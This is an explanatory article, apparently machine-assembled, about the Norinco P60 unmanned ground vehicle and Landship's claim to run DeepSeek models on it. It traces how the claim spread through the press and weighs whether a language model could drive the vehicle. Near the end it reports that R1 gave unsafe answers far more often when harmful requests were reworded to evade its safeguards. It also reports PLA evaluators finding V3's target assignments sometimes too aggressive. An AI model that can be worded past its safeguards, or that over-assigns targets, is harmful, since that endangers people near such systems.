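# The Norinco P60 autonomous military vehicle and its reported use of DeepSeek AI models

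## What was the P60, and who built it?

In February 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a six-wheeled unmanned vehicle at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Landship, a private Chinese software firm, said soon afterward that the vehicle, which it called the P60, ran AI models from DeepSeek. In October a Reuters story, which TechCentral ran as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), spread the claim worldwide and called the vehicle the "Norinco P60".

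Norinco, short for China North Industries, develops and exports weapons and military vehicles. It also supplies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chongqing Landship Information Technology (Landship) writes software for self-driving vehicles. DeepSeek develops large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language, as ChatGPT does. It does not make weapons or vehicles. Its R1 model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, came out on January 20, 2025, four weeks before the fair opened. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described R1 as nearly as good as the top closed American models at the time, but much less expensive to develop. DeepSeek has since released newer models, including a preview of V4 in April 2026 (China Electronics News, 2026).

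R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it on their own. A Chinese policy brief, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”* (2025) ("The open-source large model DeepSeek achieves three firsts"), describes the Open Source Initiative's 2024 standard for full open source, which also requires complete code and openness about the training data. With the published weights, Landship could put a DeepSeek model in a military vehicle such as the P60 without signing a contract with DeepSeek or telling the company, so the model's presence would not show that DeepSeek had worked with Norinco or the PLA.

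### The two names

Landship's full name for the vehicle is Xingji P60. Xingji, roughly "star horse", is a brand Landship shares with its sister firm IDriverPlus. At the International Defence Exhibition and Conference (IDEX), held in Abu Dhabi from February 17 to 21, the unmanned vehicle on Norinco's booth was instead labeled CS/VP16B. Norinco was one of 59 Chinese companies at IDEX and its naval companion show, according to Al-Monitor's *China's defense companies out in full force at UAE's IDEX* (2025).

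Asia Times (2025) inferred that the P60 and the CS/VP16B are the same vehicle. Landship had said that it displayed the P60 at IDEX, and online footage showed the vehicle on Norinco's booth under the CS/VP16B label. The inference is fairly good, and the published speeds are consistent with it. Reuters gave the P60 a speed of 50 km/h in autonomous operation, and the defense news site Army Recognition gave the same figure for the CS/VP16B at IDEX. This match is only limited support, since 50 is a round number and both figures may come from the same brochure. Norinco itself is not known to have used the name P60.

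Army Recognition has been more careful than most about linking the CS/VP16B to the P60. Its article *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations*, which followed the Reuters story, used the CS/VP16B only as "an example of a carrier" for DeepSeek's models and did not call it the P60.

The vehicle may have two names because CS/VP16B refers to a type of vehicle, which Norinco offers in many versions, while P60 refers to that vehicle with Landship's software. No source confirms this, but if it is right, visitors could not have learned anything about the software from the label on the booth.

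### What the vehicle can do

Nearly all the published specifications come from Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B 6x6 unmanned all-terrain* (2025), a report from the fair that mentions neither Landship nor DeepSeek. The CS/VP16B is a 6x6, meaning the engine drives all six wheels, which helps on soft or broken ground where one or two may lose their grip. It can carry up to 1,000 kg and has a combat weight, normally the weight of a vehicle ready for action, of 2,400 kg. If that figure includes the cargo, a full load makes up about two-fifths of the total, and the vehicle is light by military standards, closer to a farm utility vehicle than to anything with armor.

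The P60 can drive itself at up to 50 km/h. A truck can tow it at 100 km/h, so a unit can bring it to the area of operations at road speed and release it there. Its hybrid drive gives it a range of 200 km, including 20 km on electric power alone. The electric range is enough for a short run near the front, where the motor's lower noise and heat make the vehicle harder to detect.

The P60 has a communication range of 2 km. A soldier can steer it by remote control, using the images and readings it sends back, only within that distance. At 50 km/h, it covers 2 km in under two and a half minutes. Beyond that range, it must drive itself or stop, unless someone relays the signal. An image-transmission system that adapts to weak networks may keep the picture usable for longer, but Army Recognition gives no greater range for it. The vehicle's usefulness therefore depends a good deal on its self-driving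 software, whatever a language model may add.

The vehicle carries supplies, equipment and people, and has room for two wounded soldiers. Reuters wrote of "combat-support operations", which for the version in Abu Dhabi meant hauling ammunition and water forward and bringing casualties back, rather than joining a firefight. Such trips are dangerous and repetitive, and using a driver exposes one more person to fire.

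Army Recognition lists other versions of the same chassis, some with automatic weapons and anti-tank missiles and others with portable air-defense missiles or rocket launchers, as well as field kitchens and ambulances. None of the reports from Abu Dhabi describes a weapon on the vehicle that Landship called the P60, and Landship's statement about DeepSeek was about that vehicle, not the armed ones.

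### The Lynx family

The CS/VP16B belongs to the Lynx line of light all-terrain vehicles. According to Army Recognition, the line appeared in public in 2008 as part of the PLA's effort to develop a light multi-purpose platform, and was initially used for transport and logistics. Reconnaissance, fire-support and combat versions came later.

The eight-wheeled CS/VP4, an early member of the family, carried a driver and five soldiers, weighed 1.75 tonnes unloaded and took a payload of 1.1 tonnes, according to Foss in *China marketing 8×8 and 4×4 ATVs*. It steered like a tank, by turning the wheels on each side at different speeds, and could pivot on the spot. Buyers could add machine guns, grenade launchers or anti-tank missiles. The next generation, the six-wheeled CS/VP16, introduced a 100-horsepower engine, independent wheel suspension and the ability to take remote-controlled weapon stations.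 Norinco then developed it into the CS/VP16B, also six-wheeled, adding hybrid propulsion and autonomous control.

The PLA has used crewed vehicles of this family for years. Photographs in Army Recognition's *Chinese soldiers perform live fire exercise with Lynx all-terrain vehicles* (2017) show soldiers of a brigade under the PLA's Tibet Military Command firing 12.7 mm machine guns from eight-wheeled Lynxes in an exercise on January 3, 2017. China's Army Medical University has also tried out a small four-wheeled ambulance version, the CS/VP11. It carries up to three wounded and two medical staff, one of whom drives, according to Dominguez's *PLA trialling field-ambulance variant of Lynx ATV*.

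Norinco showed several unmanned versions of the CS/VP16B in a video released on its Weibo account on October 15, 2021. *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles* (Cranny-Evans, 2021), written for the defense publisher Janes, describes people in PLA uniforms driving the vehicles and operating their weapons by remote control. They worked together on a single vehicle, which suggested to Cranny-Evans that one drove while the other operated the weapons. Both had a transmitter in a backpack and a large handheld controller with a display.

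The video showed armed versions of the vehicle as well as supply runs. One had a 40 mm gun and two launchers for guided missiles. Another fired a salvo from a 12-tube rocket launcher and carried a reload in the middle of the vehicle. A 120 mm mortar rose into firing position automatically, but Cranny-Evans saw no mechanism for loading it, so soldiers would presumably have to stand beside it to load it. An air-defense version had four missiles and two radars.

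Norinco therefore had unmanned vehicles of this type running more than three years before DeepSeek released R1, so whatever DeepSeek's models contributed was added to a vehicle that could already operate without a driver on board. The video shows the vehicles under remote control, so it doesn't establish when they could first drive themselves. Norinco was advertising self-driving even earlier, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2014, where it presented another hybrid 6x6 for carrying ammunition, medical supplies and casualties. Army Recognition (2014) reported that this vehicle had sensors for its surroundings, a computer for planning its path and four driving modes, including "full auto drive". The idea behind the P60, a self-driving supply carrier with six wheels and a hybrid engine, was thus more than ten years old when the vehicle reached Abu Dhabi, although a manufacturer's list of modes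 doesn't prove how well they worked. An earlier Lynx also had a hybrid engine. Army Recognition's *China unveils first Lynx hybrid 6x6 all-terrain assault vehicle* (2023) describes a gasoline-electric model that a transport helicopter can carry.

The name Lynx can also cause confusion because another Chinese company, Poly Technologies, uses it for a different vehicle. Army Recognition's *China debuts Lynx UGV pairing wheeled combat robot and ISR drone* (2026) describes this Lynx, shown at a 2026 arms fair in Riyadh, as a four-wheeled unmanned vehicle that launches a small drone.

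### Who supplied what

Norinco showed the vehicle under its own designation, but it is less clear who manufactures the chassis. Norinco presented the unmanned versions in 2021 together with China South Industries, another state arms group, and Dominguez calls the Lynx ambulance a joint product of the two. Shephard Media's *Zhuhai 2016* (2016) covered an earlier display of eight-wheeled vehicles by China South Industries but could not establish who made them. It is fair to call the P60 "Norinco's vehicle" as long as the phrase isn't taken to mean that Norinco built it.

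Landship says it supplied the self-driving software. Asia Times reports that Zhang Dezhao and several other autonomous driving specialists from Tsinghua University founded the firm in Beijing in 2012. Three years later, the same team founded IDriverPlus (Zhixingzhe in Chinese) to develop self-driving products. The two companies share the Xingji brand and a senior manager, Wang Xiao, who is chief technology officer of IDriverPlus and general manager of Landship. Wang said the company wanted to set trends in the defense sector with high-performance products at affordable prices.

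Landship said the P60 combined Landship's own civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language models, which were meant to help the vehicle process information and make decisions in complex surroundings. By this account, the vehicle carried two separate pieces of software, and Landship's handled the self-driving.

In October 2024 IDriverPlus signed a strategic cooperation agreement with a Norinco subsidiary in Harbin, which Asia Times names as Harbin No.1 Jiqi Manufacture Group, to develop unmanned all-terrain rescue vehicles. A vehicle that evacuates the wounded would fit that description, but no published source says that the Harbin company built the CS/VP16B on the booth or that the machine came out of this agreement. Four months would have been very little time to develop a new vehicle but enough to fit existing software to a chassis that Norinco had shown in unmanned form since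 2021, so the latter seems much more likely.

IDriverPlus has also long worked with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. In August 2022 the two agreed to develop self-driving systems on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and a Huawei vice president visited IDriverPlus in Beijing a few weeks later. Landship planned to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei onboard computer, according to its 2025 white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书*. Nobody has said whether the vehicle in Abu Dhabi had a Huawei computer.

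Very little else is public about the P60 under that name. Landship does not mention it in the white paper, which dates from the month of the fair, and there is no known Chinese product page or data sheet for it. All the specifications above are for the CS/VP16B and apply to the P60 only if the two are the same machine.

There is also no public evidence that the PLA has bought the vehicle. The uniforms in the 2021 video show at most that soldiers, or people dressed as soldiers, operated Norinco's demonstration vehicles. The exercise in Tibet and the ambulance trials involved crewed models. An order could exist in procurement records that no journalist has reported, so the lack of evidence does not prove that the PLA rejected the vehicle. But the PLA does sometimes announce when such vehicles enter service. Its Eastern Theatre Command did so on Weibo for the Sharp Claw I, a small tracked unmanned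 ground vehicle also made by Norinco, according to Janes' *Norinco’s Sharp Claw I UGV in service with Chinese army*. The PLA has made no comparable announcement about the P60.

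## How did the DeepSeek claim spread through the Chinese and international press?

Landship announced on February 27, 2025, six days after the Abu Dhabi fair closed, that it had deployed DeepSeek in the P60. Later accounts rely on that announcement, on press statements that Reuters did not identify, or on the Reuters story itself. No reporter claims to have seen a DeepSeek model running in the vehicle.

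### The announcement and the photograph

Asia Times' *China explores military applications with DeepSeek*, by the Chinese journalist Yong Jian, gives the fullest account of what Landship said. According to Yong, Landship had combined its own driving software with "military-use" language models from DeepSeek. The phrase probably describes Landship's use of DeepSeek's ordinary models, as no DeepSeek model made specially for armies has come to light.

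Yong's account doesn't specify which DeepSeek model the P60 used, which computer ran it or whether the two were tested together. "Deployed" could describe a model that helps choose the route or one that only answers an operator's typed questions. Landship also had a commercial interest in the claim. Its white paper, which was in circulation by February 11, ends with an invitation to possible partners and a phone number. In the same paper, Landship scheduled the work of getting R1 to run on Huawei's vehicle computer for March, which is hard to reconcile with a finished installation in February unless the P60 used other hardware.

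Asia Times illustrated the vehicle with a photograph from the website of Liangjiang New Area, a state development zone in Chongqing. Landship has an office in Yubei District, which lies partly inside the zone, so the local government had an ordinary reason to publicize the firm's trip abroad. It was also separately promoting DeepSeek that month. China Services Info's *Liangjiang launches large model service platform* (2025), a notice from the zone dated February 24, describes a question-and-answer service that runs on the full-size R1 and draws on more than 20 million words of local news, policies and encyclopedia entries.

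The photo credit shows that the zone's website carried the picture, but not what the zone's officials wrote about the vehicle or whether they mentioned DeepSeek.

In the Asia Times article, Yong attributes the DeepSeek claim to Landship, but the photo caption describes Norinco displaying "a DeepSeek-powered unmanned vehicle" and doesn't mention Landship. A reader who looked only at the picture and caption would have concluded that a state arms maker was showing off a DeepSeek vehicle. Reuters wrote something very similar months later, though there is no evidence that it drew on the caption.

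### What reporters at the fair wrote

Reporters who covered the fair did not connect the vehicle with DeepSeek. Army Recognition mentions "autonomous control functions" but not who supplied the software. Trade reporters normally work from the exhibitor's brochure, the label and what the booth staff say, so DeepSeek was probably not prominent in any of these.

A long report on the fair by Wei Ran of the Chinese state broadcaster is better evidence on this point. Huanqiu (2025), the website of the party newspaper Global Times, carried it the following week. The report does not mention DeepSeek, although Wei interviewed the head of Norinco's marketing department, Chen Xiangyu, and wrote about the company's use of AI. Wei praised its unmanned Lynx vehicles for making full use of "AI + intelligent driving" and for computing power that let them sense their surroundings accurately in difficult settings.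 Norinco had grouped its unmanned products under a slogan about digital intelligence on the modern battlefield.

The omission is surprising for February 2025, when DeepSeek was a source of national pride. Over the Lunar New Year holiday, crowds had visited the village where its founder, Liang Wenfeng, grew up. A state reporter writing about AI in a Chinese vehicle would have had good reason to use the name if Norinco's staff had mentioned it. The most likely explanation is that they didn't, either because they didn't know of any DeepSeek software or because they saw no advantage in mentioning it to foreign buyers. The omission is much weaker evidence of what was on the vehicle's computer, since a supplier can install a program that the exhibitor never advertises.

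China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, is less informative. On the fair's second day, *Chinese tech shines at UAE defense expo* (Cui, 2025) introduced a set of photographs with a general list of stealth aircraft, drones, missiles and armored vehicles. It did not mention DeepSeek, but the text is so short that the omission means very little.

### Xu Bingjun's case for military use

Chinese commentators were arguing for military uses of DeepSeek before Landship said anything about the P60. The one foreign articles quoted most prominently was Xu Bingjun, a military columnist and senior researcher at the Liaowang think tank, which is affiliated with the state news agency Xinhua. Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app*, by defense analysts Tye Graham and P.W. Singer, quoted Xu on February 21, 2025, the last day of the fair.

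Much of Xu's case was about cost. He argued that DeepSeek's models need so little computing power that the defense industry could train advanced systems on consumer-grade hardware, which would let more Chinese arms makers afford AI. He is partly right, since adapting a small published model takes modest equipment. But training a model like R1 from scratch takes much more, and DeepSeek itself used about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 data-center chips, according to Asia Times.

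Xu also thought an army could use DeepSeek on the battlefield to analyze the situation as it changed, improve its plans and predict what the enemy would do. He thought it would lead to more autonomous weapons, including drones and unmanned tanks and ships, which could reduce casualties by carrying out tasks on their own in complex surroundings. A model might also help stop network attacks by detecting unusual traffic, he said. In the passages the two outlets quote, Xu doesn't explain how a language model would control a tank or cite any trial in which one did.

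Chinese analysts believed that DeepSeek was shifting the balance of power in military AI. Graham and Singer wrote in Defense One that this might be an overstatement, because DeepSeek's models performed less well than competing ones and a chip shortage could limit their use. They thought the belief itself, in China and in the United States, might matter as much as the facts. The P60 story fit that belief well, which may partly explain why it spread so far.

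Neither outlet quotes Xu on the P60. Asia Times put his remarks about unmanned vehicles in the same article as Landship's announcement, so readers could easily take them as a comment on the P60. The article Yong cites is probably the one Defense One had already quoted. If so, Xu wrote it before the announcement and was discussing what DeepSeek might make possible.

### The Reuters story

The claim reached a much larger audience on October 27, 2025, when Reuters published the investigation *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025). Baptista and Potkin opened with the vehicle, writing that Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle in February that could carry out combat-support operations by itself. They wrote that it was "powered by DeepSeek" and called the company's AI model the pride of China's tech sector.

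This version leaves out Landship and its driving software, which the February announcement included, so "powered by" reads as if DeepSeek's AI did the driving. The sentence also refers to DeepSeek as a company, which could suggest that it had worked with Norinco, although Norinco didn't need its help to use the open weights.

The word "unveiled" also needs some qualification. Norinco had shown unmanned versions in 2021, as Cranny-Evans reported, and Army Recognition called the one in Abu Dhabi an update. If anything was new, it may have been the software, and Landship made the public statement about it.

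Landship appears much further down in the Reuters story, where Baptista and Potkin describe it as a company that "integrates AI systems into military vehicles including Norinco's" and report its white paper's claims about finding targets in satellite images. They don't mention the February announcement or connect the firm with the P60, so readers would not have learned from the story that Landship was the source of a public claim about the vehicle.

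Baptista and Potkin also cited press statements in which Communist Party officials had "touted" the P60 as an early showcase of how Beijing was using DeepSeek and AI to catch up with the United States in an arms race. They did not name the officials, quote the statements or give a date. They may have meant a release from Liangjiang, because its website had a photograph of the vehicle and party officials run local government in China, but nothing published connects the two. A development zone promoting a local software firm would also be unlikely to write about an arms race with the United States, so either the statements came from somewhere else or that part is Reuters's own reading of them. Reuters may well have had good evidence that it didn't print, but readers can't independently check the claim from what it published about the statements.

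Baptista and Potkin based their investigation on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. They acknowledged that how China's newest weapons work and how widely the army has deployed them are state secrets. Reuters "couldn't establish if all the products had been built", and a patent doesn't necessarily describe working technology. Norinco, DeepSeek and the Chinese defense ministry did not reply to questions about military uses of AI. Huawei declined to comment on whether the military was using its chips.

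These caveats don't help much with the P60. Norinco had a vehicle at its booth, so there was no question that one had been built. The software is the uncertain part, and the opening includes no caveat about it. The lack of replies is also weak evidence, because a Chinese arms maker has little reason to discuss its products with a foreign news agency, whether the claim is true or false.

### Reprints and retellings

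Reuters is a news agency, and other outlets pay to republish its stories, usually without doing their own reporting. The Jerusalem Post carried the P60 passage word for word. The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper, ran the story from an automatic feed, with a note that it had changed only the headline and that liability lay with the original publisher. Taipei Times shortened "press statements" to "statements". The Japan Times changed "A Reuters review" of documents to "A review", which makes it harder to tell who reviewed them. The many newspaper stories that turn up in a search for the P60 therefore count as a single source of evidence, even though they seem to corroborate one another.

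Headlines changed more than the text did when the story was reprinted. Reuters' headline was "How China could use DeepSeek for an era of war". One reprint, credited to Reuters, was titled *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025), with a line underneath saying that China was relying mostly on DeepSeek to build a force of such machines. The reprint opened with the same sentences as the original, but its headline described equipment already in use, while Reuters' headline had described a possibility.

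Writers who retold the story in their own words made stronger claims. On October 28, the drone news site DroneXL called the "combat-support" vehicle a "combat vehicle", wrote of the P60's "DeepSeek-powered brain", and took it as a sign of a fundamental shift in how China develops military AI. Neither Landship's announcement, as Asia Times reported it, nor the Reuters story supports the word "brain". Landship's sister firm IDriverPlus sells a self-driving product called IDriverBrain, so the word would better fit the companies' own driving software.

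DroneXL kept some of the caveats. It reported that Norinco and DeepSeek had not replied, and that Reuters could not verify one university's claims about battle planning. But it left out the warning that some of the products might never have been built, and it ended by asserting that the PLA was "already deploying it at scale". It also misattributed Reuters' own count of procurement notices to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank.

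Army Recognition covered the subject again after the Reuters story, writing that China was "standardizing on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA" and that Reuters had documented "early field uses", including autonomous ground support. On the P60, Reuters had reported only an unveiling and some press statements. It had not documented any field use of the vehicle or reported that any army unit had one.

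Army Recognition was more careful than Reuters on one point, describing Norinco's vehicle as "presented as DeepSeek powered". It then said that on a CS/VP16B, DeepSeek would sort images, detect obstacles, plan short stretches of the route and select which alerts to pass up to headquarters, but it cited no test or technical document for any of these functions. Its only new evidence about the vehicle since its February report was the Reuters story.

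## Could DeepSeek have been driving the vehicle?

DeepSeek was very probably not steering or braking the vehicle in February 2025. In its white paper from that month, Landship listed off-road driving with DeepSeek as something it still planned to demonstrate and wanted partners for. A DeepSeek model could still have done a smaller job on board, such as turning an operator's typed order into a destination.

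### How a self-driving vehicle works

A self-driving vehicle repeats the same steps many times a second because its position keeps changing. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) take readings of the surroundings. Software uses these readings to work out where the vehicle is and what is near it. A planner then chooses a path for the next few seconds, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

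Open country makes each step harder. It has no lane markings and often no usable map, and mud, sand or loose rock changes how the vehicle responds to the controls. In *Real-Time Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Complex Terrains*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine data on the vehicle's position and heading with camera images and lidar point clouds (sets of 3D points).

A Carnegie Mellon University report, *Towards Off-road Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes two common ways to plan and control a vehicle's movement. In model predictive control, the computer simulates many possible moves with a mathematical model of the vehicle and carries out the best one. This takes too much computing to plan far ahead in real time. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to drive beforehand by trial and error. The trained network takes little computing to run, but it has trouble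 learning in places full of obstacles.

Neither method needs a language model, and Norinco's unmanned Lynxes of 2021 predate DeepSeek's.

### Where a language model could fit

A language model is most useful before the driving starts. If an operator typed an order to take water to the second platoon, stay off the ridge road and bring back anyone who is wounded, a model could turn it into a list of stops and restrictions for the planner, and prompt the operator to clarify anything unclear. A model that also reads images could report that a fallen tree blocks the track and suggest a way around it. Text needs far less bandwidth than video, which is useful over a weak radio link for a vehicle with a communication range of 2 km.

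Researchers have also let such models influence the driving itself. In *VLAD* (Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, gives high-level commands to a separate driving network. This cut the average collision rate by 31.82% compared with earlier methods on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real city streets. *VLM-UDMC* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried a similar division of labor on a full-size vehicle in city driving, and the vision-language model in *DiffVLA* (2025) also guides a separate planner. In all three, the language model guides the driving, but another component works out the vehicle's movement.

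Some production cars go further and use a single "vision-language-action" model, which developers train specifically to drive. It takes in camera images and produces driving actions. 42HOW's *Is DeepRoute IO 2.0 Redefining Autonomous Driving?* (August 2025) reported that the Li i8, which uses such a model, was already in mass production, and that Huawei said it did not use the technology.

R1 is a different kind of model, which DeepSeek trained mainly on problems in mathematics, coding and science. It takes in only text, so another program would first have to put the scene into words or numbers. *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that introduced the model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that R1 was weak at producing structured output, could not use tools such as calculators, and sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions. Weak structured output would be a problem in a vehicle,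 because the planner needs its instructions in an exact format.

A company could also put DeepSeek in a vehicle without using it to drive. On February 17, the day the Abu Dhabi fair opened, SAIC Volkswagen introduced an SUV that uses DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot for conversation in the cabin, according to S&P Global's *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit*. A similar installation in the P60 would have made Landship's announcement true.

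### Landship's schedule

The white paper is the best evidence of what Landship had working at the time. One copy was downloaded on February 11, according to its stamp, six days before the fair opened and 16 days before Landship announced that DeepSeek was already in the P60. Most of the paper describes what DeepSeek could do for armed forces in general, but it ends with a dated research plan.

In March 2025, Landship planned to get R1 running on the Huawei MDC, an onboard computer for automated driving, and demonstrate language understanding and decision support at 5 Hz, or five outputs a second. In April, it planned to do the same at 1 Hz with Janus-Pro 7B, a DeepSeek model that handles images. For later in the year, it planned off-road driving, a quadcopter drone that picks out camouflaged targets, and a mission manager that breaks orders given in ordinary language into tasks. Landship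 also planned to move its software to two other chips, Huawei's 310P and one from the Chinese firm Rockchip.

The dates after April are uncertain because the plan has five dates for six items. Asia Times listed the two chips under June and left out off-road driving. The off-road demonstration seems to have been planned for June or later. Asia Times also presented the plan as Huawei's goals for 2025, but the plan's heading identifies it as Landship's research plan, and only Landship's name is on the cover of the white paper.

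The off-road driving demo matters most for the P60. Landship called it "end-to-end + VLM", meaning that it would combine a vision-language model with a single network that turns sensor readings into a path or driving commands. Even here, the vision-language model might only have advised the driving network, as in *VLAD*. Landship scheduled the demo for months after the P60 appeared in Abu Dhabi, and a page later it invited partners to work on end-to-end off-road driving with DeepSeek. Landship therefore probably did not have such a system running in a vehicle when it wrote the plan.

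The February 27 claim may still be true in a narrower sense. Landship could have finished the work on R1 a few weeks early, run a small model on an ordinary computer in the vehicle, or connected the P60 by radio to a server. Any of these would count as deploying DeepSeek without putting the model in charge of the steering. In the announcement, as Asia Times reported it, Landship didn't claim that the model steered the vehicle.

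### How far the vehicle travels between outputs

Landship's target rates indicate roughly which jobs the models could have done if they had run that fast. At 50 km/h, its top speed when driving itself, the vehicle covers 13.9 m each second. It would therefore travel 2.8 m between R1 outputs at the target of 5 Hz, and 13.9 m between Janus-Pro outputs at the target of 1 Hz.

One output a second is too slow for avoiding obstacles at that speed. If a ditch came into view 10 m ahead just after the model received an image, the vehicle would be in the ditch before the model received the next one. With a controller that sends 50 commands a second, the vehicle moves only 28 cm between commands. One output a second would be enough for describing what lies ahead to an operator, or for judging from a distance whether a track is passable. The delay would also matter less at low speed. At 10 km/h, the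 vehicle covers 2.8 m in a second, which is as far as it would travel between outputs at full speed if the model produced five a second.

Five outputs a second could be enough for a model that suggests a path and leaves a faster controller to follow it, but Landship doesn't explain what it counts as an output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and R1 can write a lot of them while reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that it used fewer than 100 tokens on a question as easy as 1+1 and an average of 8,793 on problems from mathematics competitions.

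If answering a question about the route takes 100 tokens, five complete answers a second would require 500 tokens a second, which would be difficult for a computer in a vehicle. If Landship meant five tokens a second, a single answer would take 20 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 278 m. Landship could have trained a version of R1 to skip the reasoning and answer in a word or two, but the reasoning was much of what made R1 attractive.

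### Would the model fit on board?

R1 has 671 billion parameters. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This saves a lot of computing but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts the parameters of V3, a DeepSeek model of the same size, at about 1,250 GB when stored at the common precision of 16 bits each. Storing them at 8 bits would still take more than 600 GB.

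A vehicle with a payload of 1,000 kg could carry a server with that much memory. But the server would be expensive to send toward the front and would use a lot of power, and Landship proposes a computer made for cars. Landship doesn't give that computer's memory or specify which version of R1 it would run, but a small version is by far the most likely.

DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller versions, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues made these by further training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, a process called distillation. At 16 bits per parameter, the version with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB. If the P60 ran one of these smaller versions, it used a model that Alibaba or Meta had built and DeepSeek had trained further.

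The distilled versions are also weaker. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems on the first attempt and the smallest version 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for the full R1. These scores are weak evidence of how well any of the models would handle a supply run, but they show that praise for R1 doesn't automatically apply to a model that fits in a vehicle.

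A guide on the Chinese developer platform GitCode suggests that at least one chip in Landship's plan could run a model with 7 billion parameters. It explains how to run one of Alibaba's vision-language models on Huawei's 310P so that a robot can follow written directions. The model produces moves such as "forward" or "turn left", and other software converts them into motor speeds. Users first have to train the model on navigation data. The guide's example is also much easier than driving on a battlefield, since the robot only has to leave the living room, go down a hallway and stop beside a bed.

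Janus-Pro 7B is small enough too, but it works with small images. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Janus-Pro* that the input is limited to 384 × 384 pixels, which hurts performance on fine-grained tasks such as reading text. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 58 m wide at a distance of 50 m. In an image 384 pixels wide, a person half a meter wide at that distance would be about three pixels across, and the P60 at full speed would reach that person in 3.6 seconds. Landship could give the model enlarged sections of the picture, but the model would then have several images to process at a rate of one a second.

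### Doubts among PLA authors

Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy also considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation article by Cheung and Lau (2025). The article cites a June 2025 paper by Wang Pengfei, Liu Hongqin and Chen Xiangchun of the academy on the prospects for unmanned combat systems.

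Cheung and Lau then describe V3 as "more compact" than R1 and better suited to such platforms. DeepSeek's own papers contradict this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used for each token, and Guo and colleagues trained R1 on top of V3's base model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, lists the same figures for both. The academy's authors may have meant that V3 needs less computing per question, since it normally answers without R1's long written reasoning. Or someone may have confused V3 with one of the distilled versions. In either case, a computer without enough memory for R1 could not hold V3 at the same precision.

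According to Cheung and Lau, the academy's experts also had doubts about V3. They found its reasoning shallower than R1's and its tactical suggestions sometimes unstable or risky, for example when it assigned targets too aggressively. In their evaluations, defense research institutes noted that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small to support firm statistical conclusions. Fluctuating response times would be a particular problem in a moving vehicle. Even if the model averaged five outputs a second, an occasional output might take two seconds, in which time the P60 can travel 28 m.

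Other Chinese researchers were more hopeful. In one study that Cheung and Lau cite, they put DeepSeek at about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concluded that it can run on drones. The ratio is hard to check because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model is far too large for a drone's computer either way. The conclusion makes more sense for a distilled version.

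### What Landship promised and what it conceded

Landship promises far more in the body of the white paper than in its research plan. It says DeepSeek can help unmanned ground vehicles sense terrain, obstacles and enemy targets, plan the best path, and choose a weapon and a method of attack. It also credits DeepSeek with encrypting military data, jamming enemy drones and improving the shape of aircraft. These tasks require very different kinds of software, and Landship reports no test of any of them. It also says DeepSeek can combine text, images and speech, although R1 handles only text and Janus-Pro only text and images.

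The published DeepSeek models do not update their own parameters as new military data and battlefield conditions come in, although this has also been promised. Their parameters stay fixed while they run, and changing them takes more training. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A unit could retrain a small version at a base with data from earlier missions, but someone would still have to choose the data, run the training and check the model for new faults before sending the vehicle out again.

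Landship contradicts itself on how well people can understand the model's decisions. Early in the paper, it says R1's step-by-step reasoning makes them easier to explain. A later chapter on challenges says the decision process is complex and not transparent enough, which makes it hard for commanders to understand and trust. The later passage is more realistic, because written reasoning gives an operator something to check but may not show what produced the answer.

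In the same chapter, Landship acknowledges that the technology still carries risks in complex and changing military settings. For example, an unmanned platform could fail under electronic interference or in bad weather and cause the whole operation to fail. Landship also leaves open who would be responsible when something goes wrong, and calls for rules on autonomous weapons that might hit the wrong people. The question of responsibility would also arise if an unarmed supply vehicle ran someone over.

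A vehicle that takes orders in ordinary language would have to reject bad ones. Guo and colleagues report that when DeepSeek's testers worded harmful requests to get around R1's safeguards, it gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the plain requests. The tests were about harmful text rather than driving, but they show how much the wording of a request can change what R1 does. DeepSeek's online service has an extra filter that cut the 85.9% rate to 4.3%, but anyone who runs the downloaded model in a vehicle has to build their own filter.

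### Whether the demonstrations took place

All the dates in Landship's plan had passed by the end of 2025, but there is no known published account of any of the demonstrations. Reuters reported no results when it wrote about the white paper that October, seven months after R1 was due to run on the Huawei computer. A defense supplier can have good reasons to keep a test for military customers quiet. But Landship had publicized the P60 and was looking for partners, so it would have had strong reason to advertise a vehicle that drove itself across rough ground with DeepSeek's help.

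## What do procurement records show about the PLA's use of open-weight Chinese models?

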